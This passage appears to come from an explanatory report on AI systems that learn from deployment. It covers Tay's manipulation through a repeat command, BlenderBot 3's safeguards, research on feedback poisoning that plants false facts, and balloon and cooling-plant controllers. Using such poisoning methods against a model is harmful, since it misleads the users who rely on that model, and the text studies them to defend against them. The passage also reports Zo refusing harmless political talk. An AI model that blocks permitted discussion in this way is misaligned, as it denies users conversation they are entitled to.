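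Dictation probably accounts for most of Tay's worst tweets, and old training data explains the rest at least as well as live learning does. But users can corrupt a bot that does learn from them. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after it went live. The developer found from the logs that one vitriolic user was responsible, and the bot still lapsed occasionally several months later. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but it is better evidence of corruption by learning than anything public about Tay, because the developer could trace the cause.

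The explanations have different consequences for training.

| Source of the offensive tweets | Would a controlled first stage of learning have helped? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation by users | No, because Tay learned nothing from it | Ask testers to attack the bot, then remove the command |
| Live learning from users | Only until the bot began learning from Twitter | Check new material before the bot uses it in public, and limit each user's influence |
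| Old tweets in the training data | Not if the controlled stage used the same data | Clean the data and filter the output |

If old tweets caused Tay's vile replies, even a careful trial with friendly users could have missed the problem. For example, if one reply in 10,000 was vile, a trial of 3,000 replies would have had a 74% chance of containing none. Tay's 96,000 public tweets would have included about ten, enough to cause a scandal.

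### An extra burden of care

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) use Tay to illustrate a problem with all "learning software", meaning software that changes its program in response to its interactions. They argue that developers who let such software interact with the public have ethical responsibilities beyond those of other programmers.

Companies normally test a program against a specification, and its code stops changing when it goes on sale. If a user then reports an error, somebody understands the code well enough to find and correct the cause. Learning software keeps changing as it runs, and its developers may be unable to tell which part of a neural network produced a given behaviour. Miller and colleagues argue that developers therefore cannot be confident about what it will do and should plan for surprises. Microsoft may not have foreseen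 this particular attack, but they say it should have foreseen that Tay might behave in some unexpected way.

The three had held this view for years. In 2008 they wrote that not knowing how an agent will eventually behave is itself an ethical lapse, and that its buyers and trainers share responsibility with its designers. In 2011 they said they preferred "boringly predictable" agents to ones that imitated human adaptability.

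They also regard a release like Tay's as research on people. At an American university, an institutional review board, the committee that vets experiments on human subjects, would probably have objected to Tay's unpredictable responses. Microsoft did not need such a board's approval. They further complain that Tay was deceptive, because a picture of a young woman accompanied every tweet, while users had to search for the text identifying Tay as a bot.

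They derive four imperatives from this. The first is that developers must control the initial learning environment so that it encourages good behaviour and isolates bad behaviour. Microsoft should have recruited volunteers, regulated what they could say to Tay, then varied the conditions and recorded how its responses changed.

The second is better law, including something like a review board for all learning software that interacts with the public. They argue that developers and enthusiasts are too close to the decision about how much risk other people should bear. They give the example of a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which was not learning software. The driver who died had chosen to use Autopilot, but the driver of the lorry that the car hit had not.

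Their third imperative is that developers be exceptionally open about what they do not know, because a review board cannot judge a system without that information. The fourth is more testing, safety features and filtering, and longer lead times, before the software affects anyone outside the development process. Developers should make a limited release only after thorough testing in a controlled environment, and should then tell users about the software's vulnerabilities as well as its advantages.

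Miller and colleagues consider human monitoring a minimum professional standard, especially during the first 24 hours. They say monitoring would have kept all offensive output from the public, which would have required someone to approve each tweet before it appeared. The attackers would not have known whether they had corrupted Tay, and would have lost their audience.

Human approval was feasible at Tay's scale. At 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds per tweet, Microsoft would have needed about 17 people checking tweets at any one time. For a service as large as XiaoIce, checking just one reply a day to each of 40 million users would take nearly 14,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Human approval therefore suits a limited release much better than general use.

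The paper recommends a safer way to learn about conversation, used by Candid, a social media platform whose software learned to score users' posts and withheld those beyond a cut-off. The software published nothing of its own, so a mistake affected one person's post instead of a large audience. Miller and colleagues suggest adding an appeal process, through which developers could use borderline posts to guide the learning.

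The comparison with Tay is only partly convincing. Microsoft wanted Tay to take part in conversations, and a program doesn't learn to do that by learning to judge them. A classifier's mistakes can also affect more than isolated individuals. The paper mentions that Google's photo software had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Still, a chatbot could use Candid's separation between learning from the public and speaking to it.

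Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, mentioned a similar option in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), which was to stop Tay from using newly learned material in public. Hammond thought such measures would only disguise Tay's lack of understanding, and wanted to give it enough knowledge to recognise when somebody was trying to manipulate it. That would be the better solution if it worked, but Microsoft could have held back new material immediately.

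### Lee's case for learning in public

Lee had already argued the opposite in Microsoft's apology. He wrote that developers cannot predict every way people will misuse an AI system, so they need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". He added that they should do so cautiously and improve step by step.

He was right about the limits of prediction. Even with a message board full of people trying to provoke Tay, it took nearly six hours for someone to find the repeat command, and they found it by luck. A tightly regulated environment could also hide the problem. If the volunteers are polite and the developers filter what they say, the bot gets no practice with the people who will later attack it. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in agents whose experience was all harmless. Miller and colleagues do not explain how a bot that had learned only from well-behaved volunteers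 would cope with Twitter. They also do not specify a minimum lead time or a test result that would permit release.

But Lee's argument supports only exposing a bot to many people, and Microsoft also published the bot's replies immediately. Microsoft could have invited several thousand volunteers to attack Tay in private conversations, which would have tested it against hostile users without exposing bystanders to its replies. Such a trial would still have missed some attacks, and a small public release could have followed it.

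Lee also doesn't suggest that Tay conversed any better after 96,000 tweets than before. Microsoft's clearest lesson was not to let strangers dictate a bot's tweets, and it could have learned that from a few hostile testers.

Miller and colleagues rely too heavily on Tay as an example of the dangers of learning. If the main cause was a repeat command, Tay's failure was an ordinary software fault that ordinary testing should have caught. Their case for controlling what an agent learns and who sees the results is still sound, but it rests on the general difficulty of predicting adaptive agents, and Tay adds little to it.

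### Zo, the cautious successor

Microsoft began testing another chatbot, Zo, on Kik in December 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*). People had to request an invitation, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016). The restriction was an attempt to prevent abuse. ITPro's *Microsoft reveals Zo chatbot as follow-up to Tay* described Zo as still learning about language from real conversations.

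Microsoft also restricted what Zo would talk about. *Microsoft's new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn't always make sense* (TechCentral.ie, 2016) reports that the bot declined to discuss politics, and that even a casual mention of Donald Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan prompted a refusal. If a user kept pressing a sensitive subject, Zo left the conversation. These restrictions blocked harmless discussion but still let some offensive remarks through. In 2017, Zo told a reporter that the Quran was very violent.

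Microsoft kept Zo running until 2019. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told an interviewer in 2023 that Tay was one of the events that made Microsoft take AI safety and ethics seriously, according to Fortune (2023). He did not conclude that the company should never try such a thing again.

Zo avoided a collapse like Tay's, but Microsoft had limited its users and its topics at the same time, so it is unclear which restriction helped more. Neither would stop a malicious user with an invitation from teaching a bot bad habits in permitted conversations. Later developers addressed that danger more directly. BlenderBot 3's developers, for example, kept public conversations separate from training.

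## BlenderBot 3, which kept public conversation apart from training

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022, partly to collect conversations for training a better one. Its researchers knew what had happened to Tay, so they let the public talk to a frozen model and decided afterwards which parts of the conversations a new model should learn from. Users could not corrupt the bot, but it still offended some of them, and the improved version took most of a year.

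### From conversation to new model

In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) call their plan continual learning, but they explain in a footnote that they mean periodic retraining in large batches. The bot combined a language model with an internet search engine and a memory. The memory held short summaries of what the user had said, such as "I have a black cat", so the bot could adapt a little to that person.

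The plan had five steps:

1. A user chats with the frozen model on a public website. A safety classifier, a program trained to recognise offensive text, checks both sides of the conversation, as does a list of suspect words. If either raises an alarm, the bot changes the subject.
2. The user can give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A thumbs down opens a menu of reasons, such as "off topic", "nonsensical" or "rude".
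3. Researchers remove identifying details, pay other people to judge a sample of the messages, and filter out data from users who seem hostile.
4. They train a new model offline to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones.
5. They evaluate the new model, and release it only if the results are satisfactory.

Shuster and his co-authors wrote that nobody should deploy a model trained on the new conversations without a sufficient study of its safety, but they did not say what would count as sufficient.

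Meta had already tested the cycle of conversation, feedback and training in a controlled environment. For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) paid people to hold about 14,000 conversations with Meta's chatbots on tasks such as finding a healthy recipe or choosing gravel for a driveway. The workers rated each reply, and could explain what was wrong with it or supply a better search query or answer. With the best combination of feedback, one bot's share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 47.0% and another's from 49.3% to 59.1%. A second round of conversations and training further improved the scores on automatic tests. Feedback on which step had failed, such as the search query, helped more than a good-or-bad rating. But the researchers suspected that unpaid users would tire of such detailed questions, and the public website relied mainly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down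 ratings.

Meta then ran a small public trial with users recruited through advertisements, who marked 0.16% of 9,197 replies as rude or inappropriate. Xu, Ju and colleagues reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) that the trial was a poor guide to the full launch, because its users were much less hostile than the people who arrived after the bot had appeared in the press and on social media. Many of these later users wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Facebook and its chief executive. A developer who widens access in steps assumes that early users resemble later ones, but publicity can change who uses the system.

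### The first weekend

BlenderBot 3 gave offensive and false replies within days. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) describes screenshots in which the bot claimed that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". The bot also called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "too creepy and manipulative", according to the American news site GovTech.

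No user could have taught the model these things, because its parameters had not changed since launch. Keeping conversation apart from training does not correct faults that a model already has. Outdated training text or search results could explain the claim about Trump, and users can also steer a bot within a single conversation. ABC17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus as saying that such systems "just don't understand the world that they're talking about".

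Meta kept the website running. Joelle Pineau, who managed its fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that robust chatbots could not be built without public trials. In a note added to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate. Users had to confirm that they were over 18, accept that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and promise not to deliberately provoke offensive statements. Fortune (2022) also noted that Meta had been open about the bot's errors from the start.

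Pineau's percentage understated the problem. Paid reviewers later judged a sample of replies for Meta and found 1.1% inappropriate, about eleven times the share that users had flagged. The reviewers objected to 2.4% of replies in hostile conversations and 0.6% in ordinary ones, but users flagged about 0.1% in both. People who set out to provoke a bot have little reason to report their success. At the reviewers' rate, about 30,000 of the 2.76 million replies that Meta analysed were inappropriate. But each one went to a single adult who had accepted the risk, whereas Tay had insulted bystanders in public.

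### Judging users by their whole record

Hostile users can also corrupt the training data by giving bad replies a thumbs up or good ones a thumbs down. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to detect these users. It is hard to tell from one odd label whether a user is malicious, careless or right about a difficult case, so several of the methods use everything that user has submitted.

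In their main experiments, users label messages as safe or unsafe. The researchers train a checking model on most of the labels and use it to judge the rest, then repeat this with different parts held back until it has judged every label. Each label gets a trust score

f = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the user called the message unsafe and 0 if the user called it safe, and p is the checking model's probability that it is unsafe. The score is high when the user and the model agree. One method then combines this with the person's record:

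score = αf + (1 − α)g

where g is the average trust score of the person's other labels, and α sets how much weight the label itself gets. The method discards labels that score below a cut-off.

In an invented example, α and the cut-off are both 0.5. Ana and Ben each label a borderline message "safe", and the checking model gives both messages a 60% probability of being unsafe, so both labels have f = 0.4. A filter that used only single labels would discard both. But Ana's other labels average 0.85, so this one scores 0.625 and the filter keeps it. Ben's other labels average 0.2, so this one scores 0.3 and the filter discards it. A third user, Cal, submits only veiled insults and labels them all "safe". The checking model fails to detect the insults and gives each a 20% probability of being unsafe, so Cal's labels all score 0.8 and the filter keeps them.

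Ju and his co-authors tested their filters on real messages with simulated hostile users. When every user was honest, a classifier trained on the labels had an error rate of 4%. When half the users were hostile and gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Filtering single labels reduced it to 19%, and the combined score reduced it to 15%. The best filter removed every user who disagreed with the checking model too often, then removed any remaining labels that disagreed with that model. It reduced the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% that the researchers achieved by removing exactly the right labels. However, only 54% of the labels it removed were hostile.

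None of the filters worked against users like Cal. These users raised the error rate to 21% with no filter, and to between 28% and 38% with the methods that used people's records. The combined score caught only 7% of their false labels. The researchers suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. They did not study repeated rounds of learning, where a model corrupted in one round might help choose the data for the next.

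### What the public's conversations were worth

Meta eventually released more than 353,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, along with 155,000 items of feedback. For its own experiments it used the 227,637 conversations collected by 17 November 2022. Xu and colleagues estimated that about 30% of conversations were hostile, but the figure depends on the definition. It is 26% if a conversation counts as hostile when the safety classifier flags more than 5% of its messages, and 47% if the cut-off is 1%. Paid judges rated a third of people's messages as bad and a tenth as inappropriate.

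The researchers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts whether people will consider a reply good. It was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out suspect users raised this to 82.0%, a much smaller gain than in the simulations. One likely reason is that many people who abused the bot still rated its replies honestly. Ordinary disagreement was also common, and the judges considered 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good.

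About 1,900 paid judgements trained a better reward model than all the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which numbered in the tens of thousands. With ten times as many paid judgements, the reward model's accuracy reached 88.8%, and adding the users' ratings made almost no difference.

The conversations were more valuable than the ratings because they showed what people say to a chatbot. After training on judged examples from the website, the safety classifier's score on such conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. The comparison favors the new classifier, because the old one was in use during those conversations and the remaining offensive replies were ones it had missed. Still, extra training on existing public collections of dialogue, without the new conversations, had not improved the chatbot.

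When the researchers trained a small version of the bot to imitate all the messages from the public, the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training on the bot's own replies, sorted into good and bad by the reward model, raised the share to 90.4%. But further experiments with the small version showed that this training also made the bot less safe, which the score did not reflect.

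| Training of the small version | Replies scored as good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| With good and bad replies from the website | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Also taught one stock phrase for changing the subject | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Taught varied phrases instead, and when to avoid them | 90.4% | 99.6% |

The bot changed the subject with a single stock phrase even in harmless conversations, much as Zo had refused harmless political talk. Teaching it when to avoid such phrases solved the problem. The safety figures are probably too favourable, because the same classifier picked out the unsafe training examples and graded the results.

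The researchers trained the full-size model, BlenderBot 3x, in three rounds. They excluded favourable examples from users who had written anything unsafe. Paid judges then compared the old and new models on 213 conversations that Meta had kept out of the reward model's training. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the share of inappropriate ones fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These conversations were all harmless up to the bot's reply, so the test did not cover the provocations that had caused trouble at launch.

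Meta tried the new model on the public website only after that, in 957 conversations. Users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old model, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. They flagged fewer replies as inappropriate but more as nonsensical. The public therefore also preferred the new model, though by less than the judges' figures might suggest.

### Ten months for one improvement

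The paper on BlenderBot 3x appeared in June 2023, ten months after BlenderBot 3 launched and about seven months after the last conversations used in the paper's experiments. During the collection period, people kept encountering faults that earlier users had already reported. A bot that learned during use might have corrected some of these faults the day they were reported.

In return, the researchers could find problems in what the bot had learned before the public used it. They found that imitating users made the bot worse, and that a bot could give better replies on average but less safe replies to hostile users. After the first round of training for BlenderBot 3x, they saw that the reward model failed to detect repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They added rules to catch these before the next round, since such gaps can lead to reward hacking.

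Safety precautions probably accounted for less than half of the ten-month wait. Meta ran BlenderBot as a research project, so it also had to anonymise data, compare several methods and write a paper. Lyft and Cursor, two services that learn from live use, have shown that retraining can take only hours. A chatbot developer could also shorten the wait by updating the safety classifier without waiting for a new language model. Human judgement is harder to speed up, but the success of 1,900 paid labels suggests that a developer needs less of it than the volume of conversation would imply.

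### Poisoned feedback since 2025

Recent research still supports judging raters by their whole record, but it has also uncovered attacks that such filters would probably miss. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed the idea further by learning a trust value α_k for each person k. The probability that this person prefers outcome a to outcome b is

P = σ(α_k(R(a) − R(b)))

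where R is the reward that the system is trying to learn and σ converts any number into a probability. A reliable rater gets a positive α_k and a careless one a value near zero. A consistently hostile rater gets a negative value, which reverses their ratings and makes them useful.

The ratings alone are not enough to identify which side is lying, because reversing the sign of R and of every α_k leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The method therefore requires reliable raters to outnumber hostile ones. In simulations where they did, it chose the right side about 99% of the time. The researchers tested it on robot control, not chatbots, but they cite two 2026 methods for language models, RE-PO and RGPO, that also estimate each rater's reliability. Reliable users probably outnumbered hostile ones on BlenderBot 3 overall, but a coordinated group could still have formed the majority on an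 obscure subject.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings could plant false facts in language models with 7 billion parameters while general test scores held steady. Meta's filter might miss such a user if nobody else discusses the subject, because it would have little to compare the ratings with. Large amounts of honest feedback may not help either, since the paper cites evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share.

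*SAFER* (2025) describes a similar danger for reward models. Reversing between 0.5% and 5% of carefully chosen ratings made the models worse at judging safety but left their scores on general chat largely intact. The same technique can also be used defensively, to find and remove bad labels. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning only partly affected models' answers to new prompts, even though the models learned nearly all the poisoned preferences in their training data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) aims to guarantee a limit on the damage from attackers who adapt while a system learns, although its test on human feedback used only a simple reward model.

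These attacks make the last step of Meta's loop more important and harder to carry out. A developer who checks only average quality could approve a poisoned model, so developers must test specifically for false claims and unsafe behaviour. BlenderBot 3x's 213 harmless conversations would probably not have revealed a planted falsehood about a subject none of them mentioned.

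## Balloons and cooling plants, trained in simulation or by small live trials

BlenderBot 3's developers needed real conversations to improve it because nobody could simulate the public well. Engineers who control machines can often use simulation instead, since physics is easier to simulate than people. Loon, a sister company of Google that supplied internet access from balloons, trained a navigation system in simulation and tested it in the air. The systems that controlled cooling in Google's data centres, and in commercial buildings in a later project, learned mostly from the real cooling plants, within limits that kept mistakes small.

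### Steering a balloon that can only rise or sink

A Loon balloon floated about 20 km up and carried the equivalent of a mobile-phone mast. It could not propel itself sideways, but it could take in air to sink or release air to rise, to try to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Its task, called station-keeping, was to remain within 50 km of a point on the ground. The balloon could measure the wind only along its own path, and forecasts for other altitudes were often wrong. At night it also had to ration its battery.

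The controller had to choose between rising, sinking and staying put every few minutes. One choice every three minutes allows 3^960 possible sequences over two days. Loon's engineers had spent years refining StationSeeker, a set of rules for making these choices. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), Loon's chief technology officer explained how the company replaced these rules with a policy learned from tens of millions of hours of simulated flight.

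The simulator combined the physics of a balloon with historical winds. Past records are too sparse to cover every wind a balloon might meet, so the researchers added random noise to generate other plausible winds, according to Osprey's commentary on the research, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*. The agent's reward, described in the newsletter article *How to Drive a Balloon*, was highest while the balloon was within 50 km of its station and halved with every 100 km that it strayed, so moving a distant balloon closer still increased the reward. The reward also included a penalty for using too much power.

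Even 20 million hours of simulated flight is about 2,300 years. The computers completed it in a few weeks, while a hundred real balloons flying without a break would have needed 23 years. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) records almost 2 million flight hours for Loon's whole fleet over the company's history. A real balloon that drifted out of its service area could also take days or weeks to return.

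### From Peru to the Pacific

Loon first flew a learned controller over Peru in July 2019, while StationSeeker steered a second balloon nearby. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to the target throughout. A comparison of two balloons is weak evidence, so Loon then ran a 39-day test over the Pacific, in which a newer version, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours.

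The learned controller's results in real flights were good, though less striking than the most quoted figures. AI Business, citing the 2020 paper in *Nature* by Bellemare and colleagues, reports that StationSeeker kept balloons in range 40.5% of the time and the learned controller 55.1%, a difference of three and a half hours a day. These averages almost certainly come from simulation. In the real flights, according to *How to Drive a Balloon*, the learned controller was on target 7% more often and used about 4 watts less power.

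Loon had chosen a place where StationSeeker was known to perform very well, which left less room for improvement, so the smaller margin does not necessarily mean that the simulator was wrong. Osprey points out that unusual winds probably made station-keeping easier during the test, and that the system might struggle to repeat its success elsewhere. The Pacific flights were a sound test of whether the policy would work outside the simulator, but they covered only one region in one season.

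Candido noticed that StationSeeker headed straight for the centre of the circle, often overshot and had to turn back. The learned controller drifted inside the circle, which used much less power. Engineers might have written a rule like this, but they had spent years tuning StationSeeker's approach.

The policy did not change in flight, but it could still respond to new information because the software kept updating its estimate of the wind by comparing forecasts with the balloons' measurements. Loon also added safeguards outside the policy. The navigation software treated storms as temporary no-fly zones, whichever controller was in use, and flight engineers supervised the fleet day and night. If a balloon lost contact with the ground for long enough, its onboard computers began a descent.

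The learned controller ran in data centres, where Loon could replace software easily. Recovering from a bad update was harder for software on the balloons, so Loon released those updates in stages, as Alexander and colleagues describe. A new release ran on one balloon for about a day before going to progressively larger numbers. Sometimes the chosen balloon floated out of the service area and did not reconnect for a long time, so the team had to pick another and start again. Loon never updated the flight-control electronics after launch.

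By December 2020 the learned controller was steering the fleet over Kenya, where Loon had opened its first commercial service in July. Candido wrote that the move from test to normal operations was quick and smooth. Loon closed in 2021 because it could not find a sustainable business, so there is little evidence of how well the controller would have worked over the long term.

### Training over many wrong simulators

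A policy can exploit details of its simulator that are false in the real world, which is one cause of the sim-to-real gap. Loon's noisy winds were a defence against this. The general method, domain randomisation, trains a policy over many simulators with randomly varied settings. Let ξ be one combination of settings, such as a robot's friction, mass and sensor delay, and let p be the distribution from which the developer draws them. The developer then looks for the policy π that maximises

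J(π) = E_{ξ∼p} [ E( r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T | π, ξ ) ]

The inner average is π's mean total reward over T steps in a simulator with settings ξ, and the outer average is across the simulators.

Suppose the friction in a robot's joint is equally likely to be low, medium or high. One policy scores 100 at medium friction and 20 otherwise, while another scores 80 in all three cases. A developer who simulated only medium friction would choose the first policy, but the second has the higher average across all three simulators, 80 compared with about 47. If the real friction is medium, a developer who chose the second policy gives up 20 points. If the real joint is stickier than any of the simulated ones, the average is no guarantee of how either policy will perform.

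In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI used this method to train a policy to turn a cube with a human-like robot hand. The software widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the policy performed well in the current range, and training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The policy's parameters were fixed after training, but it had a short-term memory that let it adjust to the particular hand during an attempt. On the real hand, it solved 60% of scrambles that took 15 turns to undo, but only 20% of the hardest ones.

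Those failure rates were acceptable because a dropped cube harms nobody. They also suggest that a modest amount of real practice may close the rest of the gap more efficiently than further simulation. The robot-grasping study by James and colleagues (2019), which Behdin and colleagues cite, is good evidence for this. It trained a network to convert randomised simulated pictures into a plain, standard version of the same scene. The network could then convert a real camera photograph as if it were another randomised picture. With no real practice, the robot picked up unfamiliar objects in 70% of attempts. After 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded in 91%, about as well as an earlier system.

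At one grasp a minute, a single robot would need three and a half days for those grasps and more than thirteen months for the 580,000 that the earlier system used. Simulation saved nearly all of those thirteen months, but the last 21 percentage points came with practice on the real robot.

### Planning with the simulator instead

More recent work suggests that Loon may not have needed to learn a policy. In *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to plan during the flight, which requires no training. Their program simulates manoeuvres for the next 12 hours, improves the best candidate step by step, follows that plan for 72 minutes and then plans again.

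On 10,000 simulated two-day flights, this planner kept balloons in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the learned controller Perciatelli44, a difference of 1.8 hours a day. The planner also let the battery run dangerously low less often. It needed about 120 times as much computing per decision, but each decision still took only 0.13 seconds.

The comparison took place in a simulator for researchers that Greaves and Castro (2022) released publicly in *The Balloon Learning Environment*. It generates winds with a neural network, and Loon had its own proprietary simulator, so Perciatelli44 may have faced conditions less like those in its training. The planner also used the same balloon physics as the simulator, an advantage it would not have in the stratosphere. But it still won when Pasetsky and colleagues gave it a much cruder model of the balloon.

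The planner relied heavily on the forecast. When the researchers increased the forecast errors to about three times their usual size, the planner lost its lead, and with larger errors the learned controller did better. One possible reason is that Perciatelli44 caps the wind speeds it receives, so extreme readings cannot take it far from the conditions it was trained on. A developer with a good simulator and a few seconds to spare per decision should try planning before running millions of hours of training, and should test both methods with forecasts much worse than expected.

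### Cooling plants that learned in service

A large building's cooling plant chills water, pumps it round the building and releases the heat outside. The operator decides which machines to run and how hard to run them, and the best combination changes with the weather and the number of people indoors.

From 2016 a machine-learning system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and human operators decided whether to use them. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 Gamble and Gao, writing for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a successor that set the controls itself. Every five minutes it predicted the effects of many possible actions and chose one that should save energy within the safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and operators could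 take back control at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data.

Lazic and colleagues showed in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) that a controller might need only a few hours of live exploration. Their controller, which regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor, began by varying the fans and water valves at random within a safe range. It used the results to fit a simple model of how each change affected the temperatures. By planning with this model, it could then cool the floor more efficiently than the existing controllers.

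Engineers already know which temperatures servers can tolerate, so the limits for exploration are clear. The random changes also provided evidence about cause and effect that ordinary records might lack. If operators always speed up the fans when the servers get hot, the records show fast fans and high temperatures together, and a naive model could treat the fans as the cause of the heat.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence may describe predictive control. However, a later paper by DeepMind and Google staff describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. For a developer deciding where to train a controller first, whether the system counts as reinforcement learning matters less than the source of the data, which in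 both cases was the working plant.

### Alternate days in two buildings

That later paper is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). With Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, the researchers tested a controller called BCOOLER at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand in such buildings changes more than in a data centre, and the plants had several chillers to coordinate. Engineers can simulate a building, but this takes substantial work, which they have to repeat for every site.

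BCOOLER started with records of how the existing rules had run each plant. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and considered about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within fixed limits. A group of neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities that had to stay in range, such as temperatures. Where the networks disagreed, BCOOLER treated the prediction as uncertain. It kept an action a only if

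μ_c(a) + ασ_c(a) ≤ u

where μ_c is the networks' average prediction for a limited quantity, σ_c their disagreement, u the limit and α the degree of caution. Say the water must stay below 9°C and α is 2. An action with a predicted temperature of 8.6°C and a disagreement of 0.1 passes, since the total is 8.8. One with a prediction of 8.4°C and a disagreement of 0.5 fails at 9.4, although its predicted temperature is lower.

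From the remaining actions, BCOOLER usually chose one with low predicted energy use and little uncertainty. Occasionally it explored by favouring actions whose energy use was uncertain. BCOOLER applied the same safety test in both cases, so exploring risked using more energy but did not relax the limits.

The limits still depended on the accuracy of the predictions. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the settings stayed within bounds, but not that the resulting temperatures would, and they sometimes had to adjust the system by hand. They could accept this because small violations did little harm. The building's own software also checked each action and could alter it or switch back to the old rules.

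The researchers retrained BCOOLER every day on all the data collected so far, and a month of operation supplied only about 10,000 examples. To measure the savings, they alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules, so that both ran in similar weather. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

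A few hours of exploration can produce a useful controller, but showing that it saves energy may take weeks. Suppose a building's daily energy use varies by 15% around its average for reasons the researchers cannot correct for. After 22 days under each controller, or about six weeks in all, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points, as large as the saving at the university.

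### Which route is quicker

The choice depends largely on how fast the real system produces useful experience. Let N be the number of experiments the agent needs, r the number of decisions the real system makes each day, and e the share of those decisions that can safely be experiments. If building and checking a simulator takes B days and training in it takes C, then simulation is quicker when

N/(er) > B + C

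Loon was far on the side of this line that favours a simulator. It needed an enormous N, and e was small because a bad manoeuvre could waste weeks. B was also low, since Loon already used simulations to run its fleet and design new balloons, and one simulator could serve every balloon.

On Google's server floor, a simple model needed only a few hours of data, and nearly every decision could be an experiment. No team could have built and checked a detailed simulator in that time. Commercial buildings fall between the two. They produce data slowly, but B is high and recurs at every site, and the old rules have already generated plenty of records.

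The formula leaves out rare conditions. A live trial in April will not include an August heatwave, no matter how many decisions the controller makes, but a simulator can produce one on demand. A cooling controller that has learned in mild weather should therefore start the summer with tighter limits or with the old rules ready to take over.

### How a fixed policy decays

Wherever a policy first learns, the machine it controls will change. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated toy they call the Rusting Pendulum. An agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there by applying torque at the hinge. At each step its reward is

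r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A²)

where θ is the rod's angle from upright, ω its speed of rotation and A the torque. The best possible reward is zero, for a rod that stands still without help. Rust adds a drag of −bω to the rod's motion, and b grows roughly with the square of time.

One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that was still learning. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse because a policy learned on a looser hinge did not push hard enough for a stiffer one, while the agent that kept learning stayed near its best. The same pattern appeared over 30 runs.

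The experiment's design favours continual learning because the rust never stops accumulating, the reward is always accurate and a fallen pendulum does no harm. Behdin and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. But this toy experiment still shows a problem with fixed retraining schedules. If rust grows with the square of time, the eighth block of 30,000 steps adds 15 times as much as the first, so a retraining interval short enough for a new machine may be much too long for an old one.

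A balloon policy may go out of date more slowly. The equatorial winds that Loon used reverse about every 14 months, and a long enough training record will include many of these reversals. Changes in the balloons themselves would be harder to anticipate. Cooling plants are more like the pendulum, since pipes foul and pumps wear, and BCOOLER's daily retraining could adjust for such changes.

Frequent retraining also lets sensor faults affect the policy. If a meter begins to under-report one chiller's electricity use, BCOOLER will learn to favour that chiller, while a fixed policy would carry on as before. Running the old rules one day in ten would help reveal a general decline, but would give up a tenth of the savings. It might not reveal the faulty meter, because both controllers would rely on the same readings, so somebody should also check those readings against the electricity bill.

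## Driverless cars, staged permits and the cost of waiting

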